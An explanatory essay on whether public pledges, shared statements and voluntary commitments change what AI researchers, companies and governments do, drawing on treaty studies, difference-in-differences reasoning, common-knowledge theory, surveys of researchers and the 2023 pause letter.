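# Do public pledges and shared statements change what AI researchers, companies and governments do?

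## Kinds of public statement and what counts as an effect

Public statements have been part of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. Researchers sign open letters about its risks, forecasters publish dates by which they expect machines to master some skill, companies promise to test their models before release, and governments issue joint declarations. Most of these statements are not enforceable in court, so their organisers rely on publicity. They expect some members of a field to act differently once everyone can see what the others believe or intend, and can see that everyone else sees it too (theorists call this common knowledge). It is hard to establish whether statements change anyone's behaviour, because they tend to appear when much else is changing.

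### Four kinds of statement

A shared statement is a text that many people sign to show publicly that they hold the same view. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, which did not commit them to any further action.

A public prediction is a published forecast precise enough for others to judge it right or wrong later. In 2002, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a human in conversation. They agreed on written rules for the test. A forecast that AI will "transform society" does not qualify because it is too vague to be proved wrong.

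A pre-commitment is a public promise to act in a stated way in future, with some penalty for breaking it. The penalty may be legal or financial, but for AI companies it is mostly damage to their reputation. Economists call a promise cheap talk if the promiser loses nothing by making it or breaking it. The commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its maker cannot keep the risks below thresholds set beforehand. Many such promises are if-then commitments, which an event triggers. In the general pattern given by the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays the model if they are not. X might be the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon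 of mass destruction. People who expect that ability soon and people who never expect it can accept the same text, since it requires little more of the sceptics than running some tests.

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that binds only if enough others act too. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, recommends such commitments for steps that would be worthwhile if every leading company took them, but costly and ineffective for one company alone. The company promises to act once it is assured that the others will, and explains how it could be assured. For example, a company might promise to hold back its next model for six months if every other frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) does so too. An if-then commitment, by contrast, usually depends on a fact about a model rather than on what competitors do.

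Texts with "commitment" in the title often contain plans, which are weaker. A plan describes what a company currently expects to do, and the company can revise it without breaking its word. AI Lab Watch urges companies to publish their plans but to keep them separate from binding commitments. In practice, companies mix the two. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a 2024 framework in which Google DeepMind wrote that, if its safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause further deployment or development "or implement additional protocols". The second option leaves the company free to continue. OpenAI's framework from the same period was firmer because it allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards.

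An aspiration states a general aim without committing anyone to a specific act that outsiders could check. In 2023 a group of AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. Two scorers working independently agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%, and ambiguous wording was a main source of their disagreement. Such agreement is a practical test of any promise, because a company risks little by breaking one if two careful readers with the same documents cannot agree whether it was kept.

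A request asks someone else to act. One example is the March 2023 open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Signers who had no such runs to pause gave up nothing, and those who did could continue them without breaking a promise.

### Audiences and levels of effect

Each statement has several audiences, which take different things from it. Fellow researchers learn how common a view is in their field. Rival companies learn what a competitor is prepared to give up, which they may match or exploit. Governments learn what rules the industry would tolerate, though they may also take a pledge as a reason not to legislate. The public may be alarmed or reassured. AI Lab Watch gives four reasons for companies to announce their good practices: the announcement draws attention to the practice, makes the company more likely to carry it out, earns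 the company credit, and helps get other companies to follow. These claims concern different audiences, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can also make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

It helps to sort the possible effects into five levels.

| Level | What changes | Evidence that would show it |
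|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the subject and discuss it | News coverage, searches, mentions in parliament |
| Private belief | People change their minds | Anonymous surveys before and after |
| Stated position | People or organisations take a different line in public | Speeches, published policies, later signatures |
| Conduct | People or organisations act differently | Budgets, staffing, tests run, releases delayed |
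| Binding rule | A law, treaty or contract creates a duty | The legal text and the penalties behind it |

An effect can appear at one of these levels without appearing at the earlier ones. A parliament can adopt a rule even if no researcher has changed their mind, and a company can change its conduct without telling anyone. A common mistake is to treat evidence of a change at one level as proof of a change at another. For instance, a new safety policy shows that a company's stated position has changed, but someone has to check what the company does to find out whether its conduct has changed too.

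Even careful scoring of companies' public documents gives stronger evidence of what they disclose than of what they do. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only where its own public documents demonstrated the practice. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Some of them may have weak security, while others may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

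Some kinds of conduct also change faster than others. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) studied a much larger set of corporate pledges, to cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by around mid-century. They measured emissions separately from management practices, such as giving the board responsibility for climate policy or tying executives' pay to it. A firm can reorganise its management fairly quickly, but cutting emissions often takes large investments and years of work. An AI company could likewise appoint a safety committee well before it cancels a release on the committee's advice.

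### Selection, common cause and additionality

Suppose that conduct really did change after a statement. The statement may be the reason, but three other explanations compete with it.

Selection means that the signers already agreed with what they signed. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) explains the problem with an imaginary drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so comparing them with the healthy afterwards mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of the disease. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that signatories were up to 27% less likely than other states to impose restrictions.

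von Stein looked at what states did before they signed. Beginning about four years ahead of signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. With other measured factors held equal, their behaviour in those years was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. The IMF's own procedure helps to explain this, because its officials encouraged members to lift restrictions first and urged them to sign afterwards. Once she had also corrected for influences that nobody can observe directly, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy, von Stein concluded that the commitment had little power of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins disputed her statistical method in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), and added that a treaty can screen its members and constrain them at the same time. On the logic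 they are right. Proof of selection shows that a raw comparison of signers with non-signers is unreliable, and it leaves open how much effect remains.

There are signs of selection in AI as well. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69% in Wang and colleagues' assessment, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so the early signers' extra weeks can explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. But they scored the companies only once, and testing this would require scores from before July 2023.

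A pledge and a change in behaviour can share a cause, such as an outside event that affects signers and non-signers alike. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have led companies both to sign pledges and to test their models more thoroughly, even if the pledges had no effect on the testing. Among the roughly 1,400 companies whose climate management Dietz and Hastreiter tracked, with and without net zero targets, the average firm had 6.5 of 13 management practices in 2019 and had added 2.8 more by 2023. Someone who looked only at the firms with targets would have seen a marked improvement and could easily have credited the targets with all of it. The threat of regulation can also be a shared cause, because a company that fears a new law has a reason both to sign and to improve, and it might have improved without signing. Coglianese and Nash reviewed voluntary environmental programmes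 in *Motivating without Mandates* and concluded that the most effective ones seem to depend on community pressure and regulatory threats. Where studies detected an effect at all, it was generally small.

The remaining possibility is that the step was already planned. Additionality is the part of a change that would not have happened without the statement, so a promise to do what one was going to do anyway has none. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but argued that this is often because the treaties require little more than the states would have done without them. The White House commitments contain a similar example. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a firm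 that sells a model has a strong incentive to advertise its abilities.

Selection and missing additionality often occur together, but they are different problems. Selection means that the companies that sign differ from those that don't, and choosing signers at random would remove it. Additionality is missing when a pledge asks only for what companies already planned to do. Choosing signers at random would not fix this, because those companies would also keep such a pledge. To detect the problem, an investigator needs evidence of what companies intended before the pledge, such as budgets or product plans. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to clarify whether they changed anything.

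### A worked comparison

In an invented example, some AI companies sign a pledge to publish a safety report with each new model, and others decline. A year before the pledge, 20% of the companies in each group publish such reports. A year after it, 60% of the signers and 50% of the others do.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| Non-signers | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
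| Difference | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |

Reporting rose from 20% to 60% among companies that signed the pledge and from 20% to 50% among companies that made no pledge. The organisers could truthfully announce that reporting among signers had tripled, but at most 10 of the signers' 40 percentage points can be attributed to the pledge ((60 − 20) − (50 − 20) = 10). Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of any common cause that moved both groups equally.

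Even the 10 points depend on assumptions. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists three as crucial: parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover.

The parallel trends assumption is that without the pledge the signers would also have risen by 30 points. Starting at the same level of 20% does not guarantee this. If the signers were already hiring safety staff and would have reached 58% without the pledge, it added 2 points, and if they would have reached 60%, it added none. Selection can therefore still bias the estimate if signers were already on a different trend from non-signers. Dietz and Hastreiter tried to limit the problem by pairing each firm that adopted a net zero target with a similar firm that had not yet done so, which cut the gap in weighted management score between the groups from 0.64 to 0.02. Such matching works only on measured characteristics.

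When signers and non-signers start at different levels, the estimated effect of a pledge can also depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or proportions. Suppose reporting had risen from 30% to 70% among signers and, as before, from 20% to 50% among non-signers. In percentage points, the pledge still appears to add 10. In proportional terms, non-signers multiplied their reporting by 2.5. The same growth would have brought signers to 75%, so the pledge appears to have lowered their reporting by 5 points. According to *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025), the estimate in most applications depends on the scale on which the analyst assumes the trends to be parallel.

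In *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out that by "no anticipation" researchers usually mean that nobody changed their behaviour because they knew what was coming, rather than the trivial point that a pledge cannot affect the past. Companies normally negotiate a pledge for months before they announce it. If future signers had already gone from 12% to 20% because of the talks, the pledge's true contribution would be 18 points. But the same early rise would appear if companies had improved for their own reasons and then signed to advertise it. Dietz and Hastreiter found that the more demanding management practices often began to improve shortly before a firm adopted its target, but dates alone cannot settle which explanation is correct.

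Effects are also harder to detect when there are few companies. With ten signers, a difference of 10 percentage points is one company. Dietz and Hastreiter had 906 firms in their matched sample, and their estimates for emissions were still too imprecise to distinguish a modest reduction from none.

The no-spillover assumption is that the pledge did not affect non-signers. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) notes that analysts often leave this assumption unstated. For public pledges it is the least plausible of the three, because the organisers usually hope to influence companies that have not signed. If 12 of the non-signers' 30 points came from firms that felt obliged to match their rivals, the background trend was only 18 points and the pledge added 22 among the signers, so 10 is no longer an upper limit. If every rival had fully matched the signers,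 the comparison would show no effect. The comparison can also overstate the effect, if non-signers do less because others have taken on the burden. An investigator can reduce these errors by comparing signers with companies that do not compete with them directly, or by checking whether the non-signers moved only after the signers had.

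## Common knowledge and why publicity might matter

A researcher who already worries about AI and sees a letter with 300 names on it learns that 300 colleagues share her worry, even though she learns nothing about the technology. She also learns that the rest of her department has probably seen the letter. The argument for publicity is that knowing these things about colleagues changes what people do.

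### Shared belief and common knowledge

Many people can hold the same belief without knowing that others hold it too. The belief becomes common knowledge only when everyone knows that everyone holds it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave an early account of this in *Convention* (1969). He began with a state of affairs, such as an announcement in a crowded room, and set three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement took place, it indicates to everyone that everyone else has reason to believe this too, and it indicates to everyone that what was announced is true. People in the room can then work out as many layers of "she knows that he knows" as they need, though Lewis did not require them to work out any.

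Robert Aumann gave common knowledge a mathematical definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He described each person's information by the situations that person cannot tell apart. Someone knows E if E is true in every situation they consider possible. K(E) means that everyone knows E, K²(E) means that everyone knows K(E), and so on. E is common knowledge if Kⁿ(E) is true for every n.

A version of an old puzzle shows that people can have shared knowledge without common knowledge. Ann and Ben each have an ink mark on their forehead, and each can see only the other's. Let E be "at least one of us has a mark". Ann sees Ben's mark, so she knows E, and Ben likewise knows it. But for all Ann knows, her own forehead is clean. If it were, Ben would see no mark and could not rule out that both of them were clean. Both people know E, so K(E) is true, but Ann does not know that Ben knows it, so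 K²(E) is false.

A visitor says aloud, "At least one of you has a mark," and asks whether either of them knows if they have one. Both say no. Ann then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Ben would have worked out from the visitor's remark that the mark was his. He did not, so she must have a mark. Ben reasons the same way, and when the visitor asks again, both say yes. The visitor told them only what each already knew, but without the remark they could have gone on answering no forever.

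Aumann also proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal. AI researchers who openly compare their estimates of risk still disagree, which suggests that they start from different probabilities or do not reason as the theorem requires. Publicity can therefore make a disagreement common knowledge without resolving it.

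Common knowledge in the strict sense is rare outside such puzzles, because someone may always have missed the announcement. Game theorists use a weaker notion, common p-belief, in which everyone believes the fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. *Beyond unison*, a paper about people making music together, notes that when p is close to 1, this supports roughly the same behaviour as common knowledge. A letter on the front page of a newspaper may come close enough to common knowledge, but one on an obscure website does not, even if every interested person finds it.

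### Public events and private messages

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that ceremonies, and advertisements during the most-watched broadcasts, help people coordinate because each member of the audience knows that the others are watching. One of his examples is Apple's 1984 Super Bowl commercial for the Macintosh, a new type of computer that would be worth more to each buyer if many others bought it too. Showing the commercial to each viewer privately would have conveyed the same facts, but no viewer would have known how many others had seen it.

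An organiser can email 100 researchers to say that most of them favour stricter safety testing, either by blind copy or with all the addresses visible. Either way, each researcher learns what the group thinks, but with visible addresses they also learn who else has been told, which makes it harder for anyone to claim ignorance later. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives an example that involves no message. The residents of an apartment building each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in their drapes, so they all know about it, but none of them knows that the others do.

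De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such differences. In their first study, 60 participants read stories in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash, either together or separately, and rated how certain they were of what one character believed about the other's beliefs. When the characters had seen the event together, participants were on average 87.7% certain that the character knew of it, and 72.5% certain of a belief with six layers of "she knows that I know". Participants also considered a sentence with 18 layers, too long for anyone to follow. For the shared event, 63.3% agreed that the character had reason to believe it, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew about the other. In a second study, which showed animated films to 57 participants, the figures were 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% for a private one.

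People seem to treat a public event as common knowledge without working through each layer of "I know that you know." Some participants, however, credited the characters with deep mutual knowledge that the story did not support. These were small studies of how people judge fictional characters, and the participants had nothing to gain or lose.

An earlier paper, *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), gave participants a real choice between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. Its four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In the version that Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes, the players were a butcher and a baker, who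 could make hot dogs and buns, which sold well together, or work separately.

Thomas and colleagues varied what players knew about the profits from working together. With private knowledge, a player knew that conditions were good but not what the partner knew. At the next level, the player also knew that the partner knew. At the third level, the player also knew that the partner knew that the player knew. For common knowledge, a loudspeaker broadcast the information to both. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that about 15% of players tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which reports a lecture by Steven Pinker, one of the researchers, gives figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

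Peters and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 and found a weaker effect. The share of participants who chose to work together rose from 39% with private knowledge to 43% and 55% at the levels in between, and to 70% with common knowledge. The order was the same as in the original experiment, but the gap between private and common knowledge was 31 percentage points rather than 70 or more. They also had to exclude 345 participants, leaving 247, which makes the size of the effect uncertain.

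A simple calculation shows why the loudspeaker helps. Suppose that working alone pays $6, and working together pays $10 if both players choose it and nothing if only one does. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p can expect $10 × p from trying to work together, which is more than $6 only if p is above 0.6. A player who doubts what the partner knows will put p lower, and will also suspect that the partner has the same doubts. The broadcast removes both doubts, but it does not force anyone to cooperate, since a player who still expects the partner to work alone should also work alone.

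The experiments may also differ from AI policy in that both players gained if both cooperated. In *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019), De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues distinguish this kind of cooperation from altruism, in which one person accepts a loss to benefit another. Common knowledge solves a problem of information. If a researcher would rather carry on while everyone else slows down, knowing exactly what the others think gives her no reason to stop. The usual worry about rival companies is that they have the same preference.

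### Thresholds

For a whole profession to act, someone has to start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled how this happens in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins in. If the action is speaking out, someone with a threshold of 0 will speak alone, and someone with a threshold of 80 will wait for 80 others. A high threshold doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, because the person may be as worried as anyone but have more to lose.

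A person's threshold is the number of others who must speak out before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would speak, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two groups would look almost identical in a survey of attitudes. Yet an observer judging by who spoke would probably conclude that the first profession was in revolt and that the second was content except for one person.

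A shared statement can get past such a gap because its signers all go public at once. Suppose an organiser promises to publish a letter only once it has 30 names. Anyone with a threshold of 29 or less can safely sign, because the letter won't appear without at least 29 others. In the group that had stalled at one speaker, exactly 30 people have thresholds that low. Once the letter is out, the person with threshold 30 speaks, then the person with threshold 31, and eventually everyone.

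A second speaker would have been enough for this group, so it didn't need 30 names, but in other groups 30 is too few. The third group in the table is like the second, except that the ten people with thresholds of 30 to 39 now all want 40 others to speak before they do.

| Group of 100 | Speaking without a letter | Speaking after 30 sign together |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2 ... 99 | 100 | 100 |
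| The same, but the person at 1 moves to 2 | 1 | 100 |
| As the second group, but the ten people at 30–39 move to 40 | 1 | 30 |

If the first group published a letter early on, its organisers would see all 100 people speak out afterwards, but everyone would have done so without the letter. In the second group, all 100 would speak out, 99 of them because of the letter. In the third, the letter would add 29 speakers, all of them signers, and lead nobody else to speak out. Predicting which of these would happen requires knowing people's thresholds, and people rarely know even their own.

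The model assumes that people see how many others are speaking, that all speakers count equally, and that nobody falls silent again. But a letter signed by the best-known people in a field might sway far more people than one with the same number of lesser-known signatories, and a letter signed by people whom the field distrusts might make others less likely to speak. The model also covers only what people say, not what they do. Someone who will sign once 30 others have signed may still not give up a research project when 30 others have given up theirs.

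### What researchers believe about one another

People learn the most from a public statement when they have been wrong about each other's views. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. In Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, each onlooker sees that the emperor is naked but assumes that the others see fine robes. To detect pluralistic ignorance, a researcher has to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think.

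Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, did this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with about 30 statements, then guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing from five ranges of 20 percentage points. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of the 6,323 who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences and journals.

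Researchers misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%. Researchers also greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted more attention to neighbouring sciences such as linguistics.

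| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 57% |
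| Ethics and scientific progress can conflict | 74% | 59% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88% | 65% |

True agreement in the table ranges from 17% to 88%, but the guesses range only from 47% to 65%. People who have no idea what their colleagues think will tend to guess near the middle, and so overestimate unpopular views and underestimate popular ones. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility, and also suggest that social media amplifies controversy, so that researchers see more conflict than there is. Which explanation is right affects what a statement could achieve, because someone who has no firm idea what colleagues think may be easy to inform but may never have relied on the guess in deciding what to do. Respondents who were completely confident of their guesses had the largest average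 error.

The sample also explains some of the gaps. Respondents guessed the views of the whole field, but Michael and colleagues could compare those guesses only with the answers of the 5% who replied. Of those, 73% worked in academia and 58% worked in the United States. Academics were much more likely than people in industry to say that private firms had too much influence (82% against 58%), so a sample with more industry researchers would have shown less agreement. The mix of respondents cannot explain every gap, because on the question about learning from other disciplines, even the 68% agreement in industry was well above the average guess of 53%.

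### The argument, premise by premise

The case for shared statements about AI risk can be set out as four premises:

1. Many AI researchers privately worry about the risks.
2. They underestimate how many of their colleagues do.
3. Their conduct depends on what they think their colleagues believe.
4. A public statement corrects the error.

If all four are true, a statement should change conduct. The argument needs every one of them, and the evidence for them is uneven.

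There is good evidence that many researchers worry. Among the NLP respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected only to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have accepted milder wording. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks. The median was again 5% when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

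But researchers can worry about AI without wanting to stop its development. Of the NLP respondents, 87% expected their field to do more good than harm in future, and 23% expected this but also thought a catastrophe plausible. Campaigners sometimes confuse the two. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe claimed that many people in AI safety privately believe progress towards human-level AI should stop, and hide this to keep their influence. One reader asked whether most of these people believed it at all, and worried that such claims would turn "genuine disagreement" into "secret dishonesty". Another pointed out that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and honestly campaign for $15. Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations that others can't check. An anonymous survey about the exact proposal would be better evidence, but it would have to separate people who oppose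 a halt from those who favour one but think it infeasible.

The second premise has weaker support than the survey's headline results suggest. Researchers guessed the field's views about right on the two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work. About 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the field already knew that opinion was divided. Researchers were also right on average about government regulation, which 41% supported, but 31% of them guessed that support was below 20%. Other researchers' overestimates balanced these large underestimates. A statement might embolden those who had underestimated support and discourage those who had overestimated it.

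These findings date from 2022, and several well-publicised letters have appeared since. If those letters affected beliefs, researchers probably misjudge their colleagues' views less now, so the next letter would have less to correct. But researchers may stay silent even when they know that half their colleagues agree with them. Critch and Krueger suggest that researchers may avoid the subject because it sounds like science fiction, because too many false alarms have discredited it, or because it has become a matter of party politics.

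The third premise matters most and has been tested least in AI. The best evidence for it comes from Saudi Arabia. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with about 500 young married men in Riyadh, who met in sessions of around 30. Asked anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The experimenters told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching service. About 23% of the men who hadn't been told the figure signed their wives up, compared with 32% of those who had.

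The difference persisted outside the laboratory. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other men's wives. The share working outside the home was only slightly higher, and that difference could easily have been chance. The men were assigned at random, so selection cannot explain these results. They show that correcting a belief about other people can change conduct, at least in the early steps, but that much of the effect can be lost before the final outcome.

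The men in Riyadh learned the figure from the experimenters, so they did not need a public declaration, let alone common knowledge in the strict sense. An organiser might achieve much the same with a well-run anonymous survey. Fear of what their neighbours would think seems to have held these men back, and the figure directly reduced that fear. A researcher at an AI company may instead have a large salary at stake, or may believe that someone else would do the work if she left, and learning her colleagues' private opinions would change neither.

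As a rough rule, suppose that a researcher takes a step if v + s × q is greater than c, where v is the value she puts on the step itself, s is how much she cares about approval, q is the share of colleagues she thinks would approve, and c is how much the step's drawbacks matter to her. If s is 10 and a statement raises q from 0.4 to 0.6, s × q rises from 4 to 6. The statement then changes the decisions only of people for whom c exceeds v by between 4 and 6. Someone with a gap of 2 would have acted anyway, while someone who stands to lose a job might have a gap of 50 and still not act. If the statement lowers q instead, some people who would have acted no longer will.

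By this rule, a statement should have most effect on steps that require little sacrifice and depend on colleagues' approval, which plausibly include choosing a research topic. Michael and colleagues suggest that a young researcher may avoid a subject she thinks important because she expects reviewers to reject her papers on it. If she has misjudged them, correcting her could well change her plans. But correcting a misperception may not always change what researchers do. Michael and colleagues found that 82% of researchers want more work that draws on other disciplines. Researchers may be holding back from such work because they think only half the field would welcome it, or, as Michael and colleagues suggest, because few people know how to get useful results from it. If the second explanation is right, telling everyone about the 82% would change very little. One could test this by giving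 the figure to a random half of a group of researchers and comparing what the two halves submitted over the next two years.

Even when people's conduct does depend on what others do, learning that others plan to act may make them less likely to act. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, told some students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to join a democracy march. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go. They may have felt that they were not needed. A researcher who reads that hundreds of eminent colleagues are now working to prevent a catastrophe might likewise feel free to return to her own project.

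The remaining premise is that a statement corrects the error. Some organisers explicitly aim to correct beliefs, including those of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, who wanted to create common knowledge of experts' concern. But a list of signatures is a poor measure of opinion because it doesn't show how many people the organisers asked, how many refused and how many never saw the text. If 500 of the 6,323 eligible NLP researchers (8%) signed a letter, readers could reasonably take this as a sign of either strong support or general indifference. A survey measures opinion better because it also counts those who disagree, though a low response rate makes its results less reliable. A letter has the advantage of naming its supporters, which makes their views harder to dismiss than a percentage.

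Organisers also decide whether to publish. A letter that attracts 12 names will probably never be released, so readers see the letters that found support. A reader who forgets this will replace one mistaken belief about the field with another, by overestimating how much of it agrees.

Publicity can also reveal that few people agree. If believers in scaling had judged their support by the average guess of 47%, the true figure of 17% would have disappointed them. Some might have stopped arguing for scaling in public, and others might have concluded that the doubters had a point. Campaigners for a halt to AI development could be discouraged in the same way if they commissioned a survey and found that most researchers opposed a halt. Such surveys are still worth doing because an accurate picture is useful to everyone else, but publicity doesn't inherently favour caution. A small share can also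 be encouraging. If the survey was representative, 17% of the field was still more than 1,000 people, and learning this might lead someone who had thought she was alone to start a workshop.

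## Statements signed by AI experts

Between March 2023 and October 2025, campaigners published four statements on advanced AI that many well-known people signed. The statements' demands differed widely, so comparing them gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of demanding more.

| Statement | What it asked for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused |
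| Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Nobody in particular |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | An international agreement on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | Governments, jointly |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans, until two conditions hold | Nobody named, but in practice governments |

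### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signers, along with three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind. Counts of the signatures differ. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports over 50,000 within two months, while *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports over 30,000.

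The organisers hoped public pressure would persuade the companies to agree to a pause. If it didn't, they wanted governments to impose one by law. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable", Fortune (2023) reported, but did not explain how anyone would verify it. Companies could keep refining their existing systems during the pause.

The threshold "more powerful than GPT-4" could refer to computing power, test scores or dangerous abilities, so a company could have met the request on one reading but not another. It also treated companies unequally, since OpenAI's rivals could have used the six months to catch up with GPT-4 while OpenAI paused work on more powerful models.

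No developer paused, and in May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and he announced it in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he presented this as its existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. So for part of the six months, OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the letter asked without being influenced by it.

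Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 signers of the letter: the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early signers at MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and the technology executive Alessandro Perilli doubted that any signer really expected one. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons given for it were wrong.

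The people who signed the letter calling for a moratorium wanted attention, but from different audiences. Some wanted to reach the developers. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that the companies had no wish to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner hoped that the letter would give the companies a justification for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference when a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, was content for the moratorium to fail if the public learned about the risks. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down, though he conceded that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

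Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, without peer review, and only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied. Signers with reservations may have been more likely to reply because they wanted to explain themselves. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that some experts sign texts they partly reject. This means that 1,000 signatures on a call for a pause don't show that 1,000 experts expect a catastrophe and want a pause.

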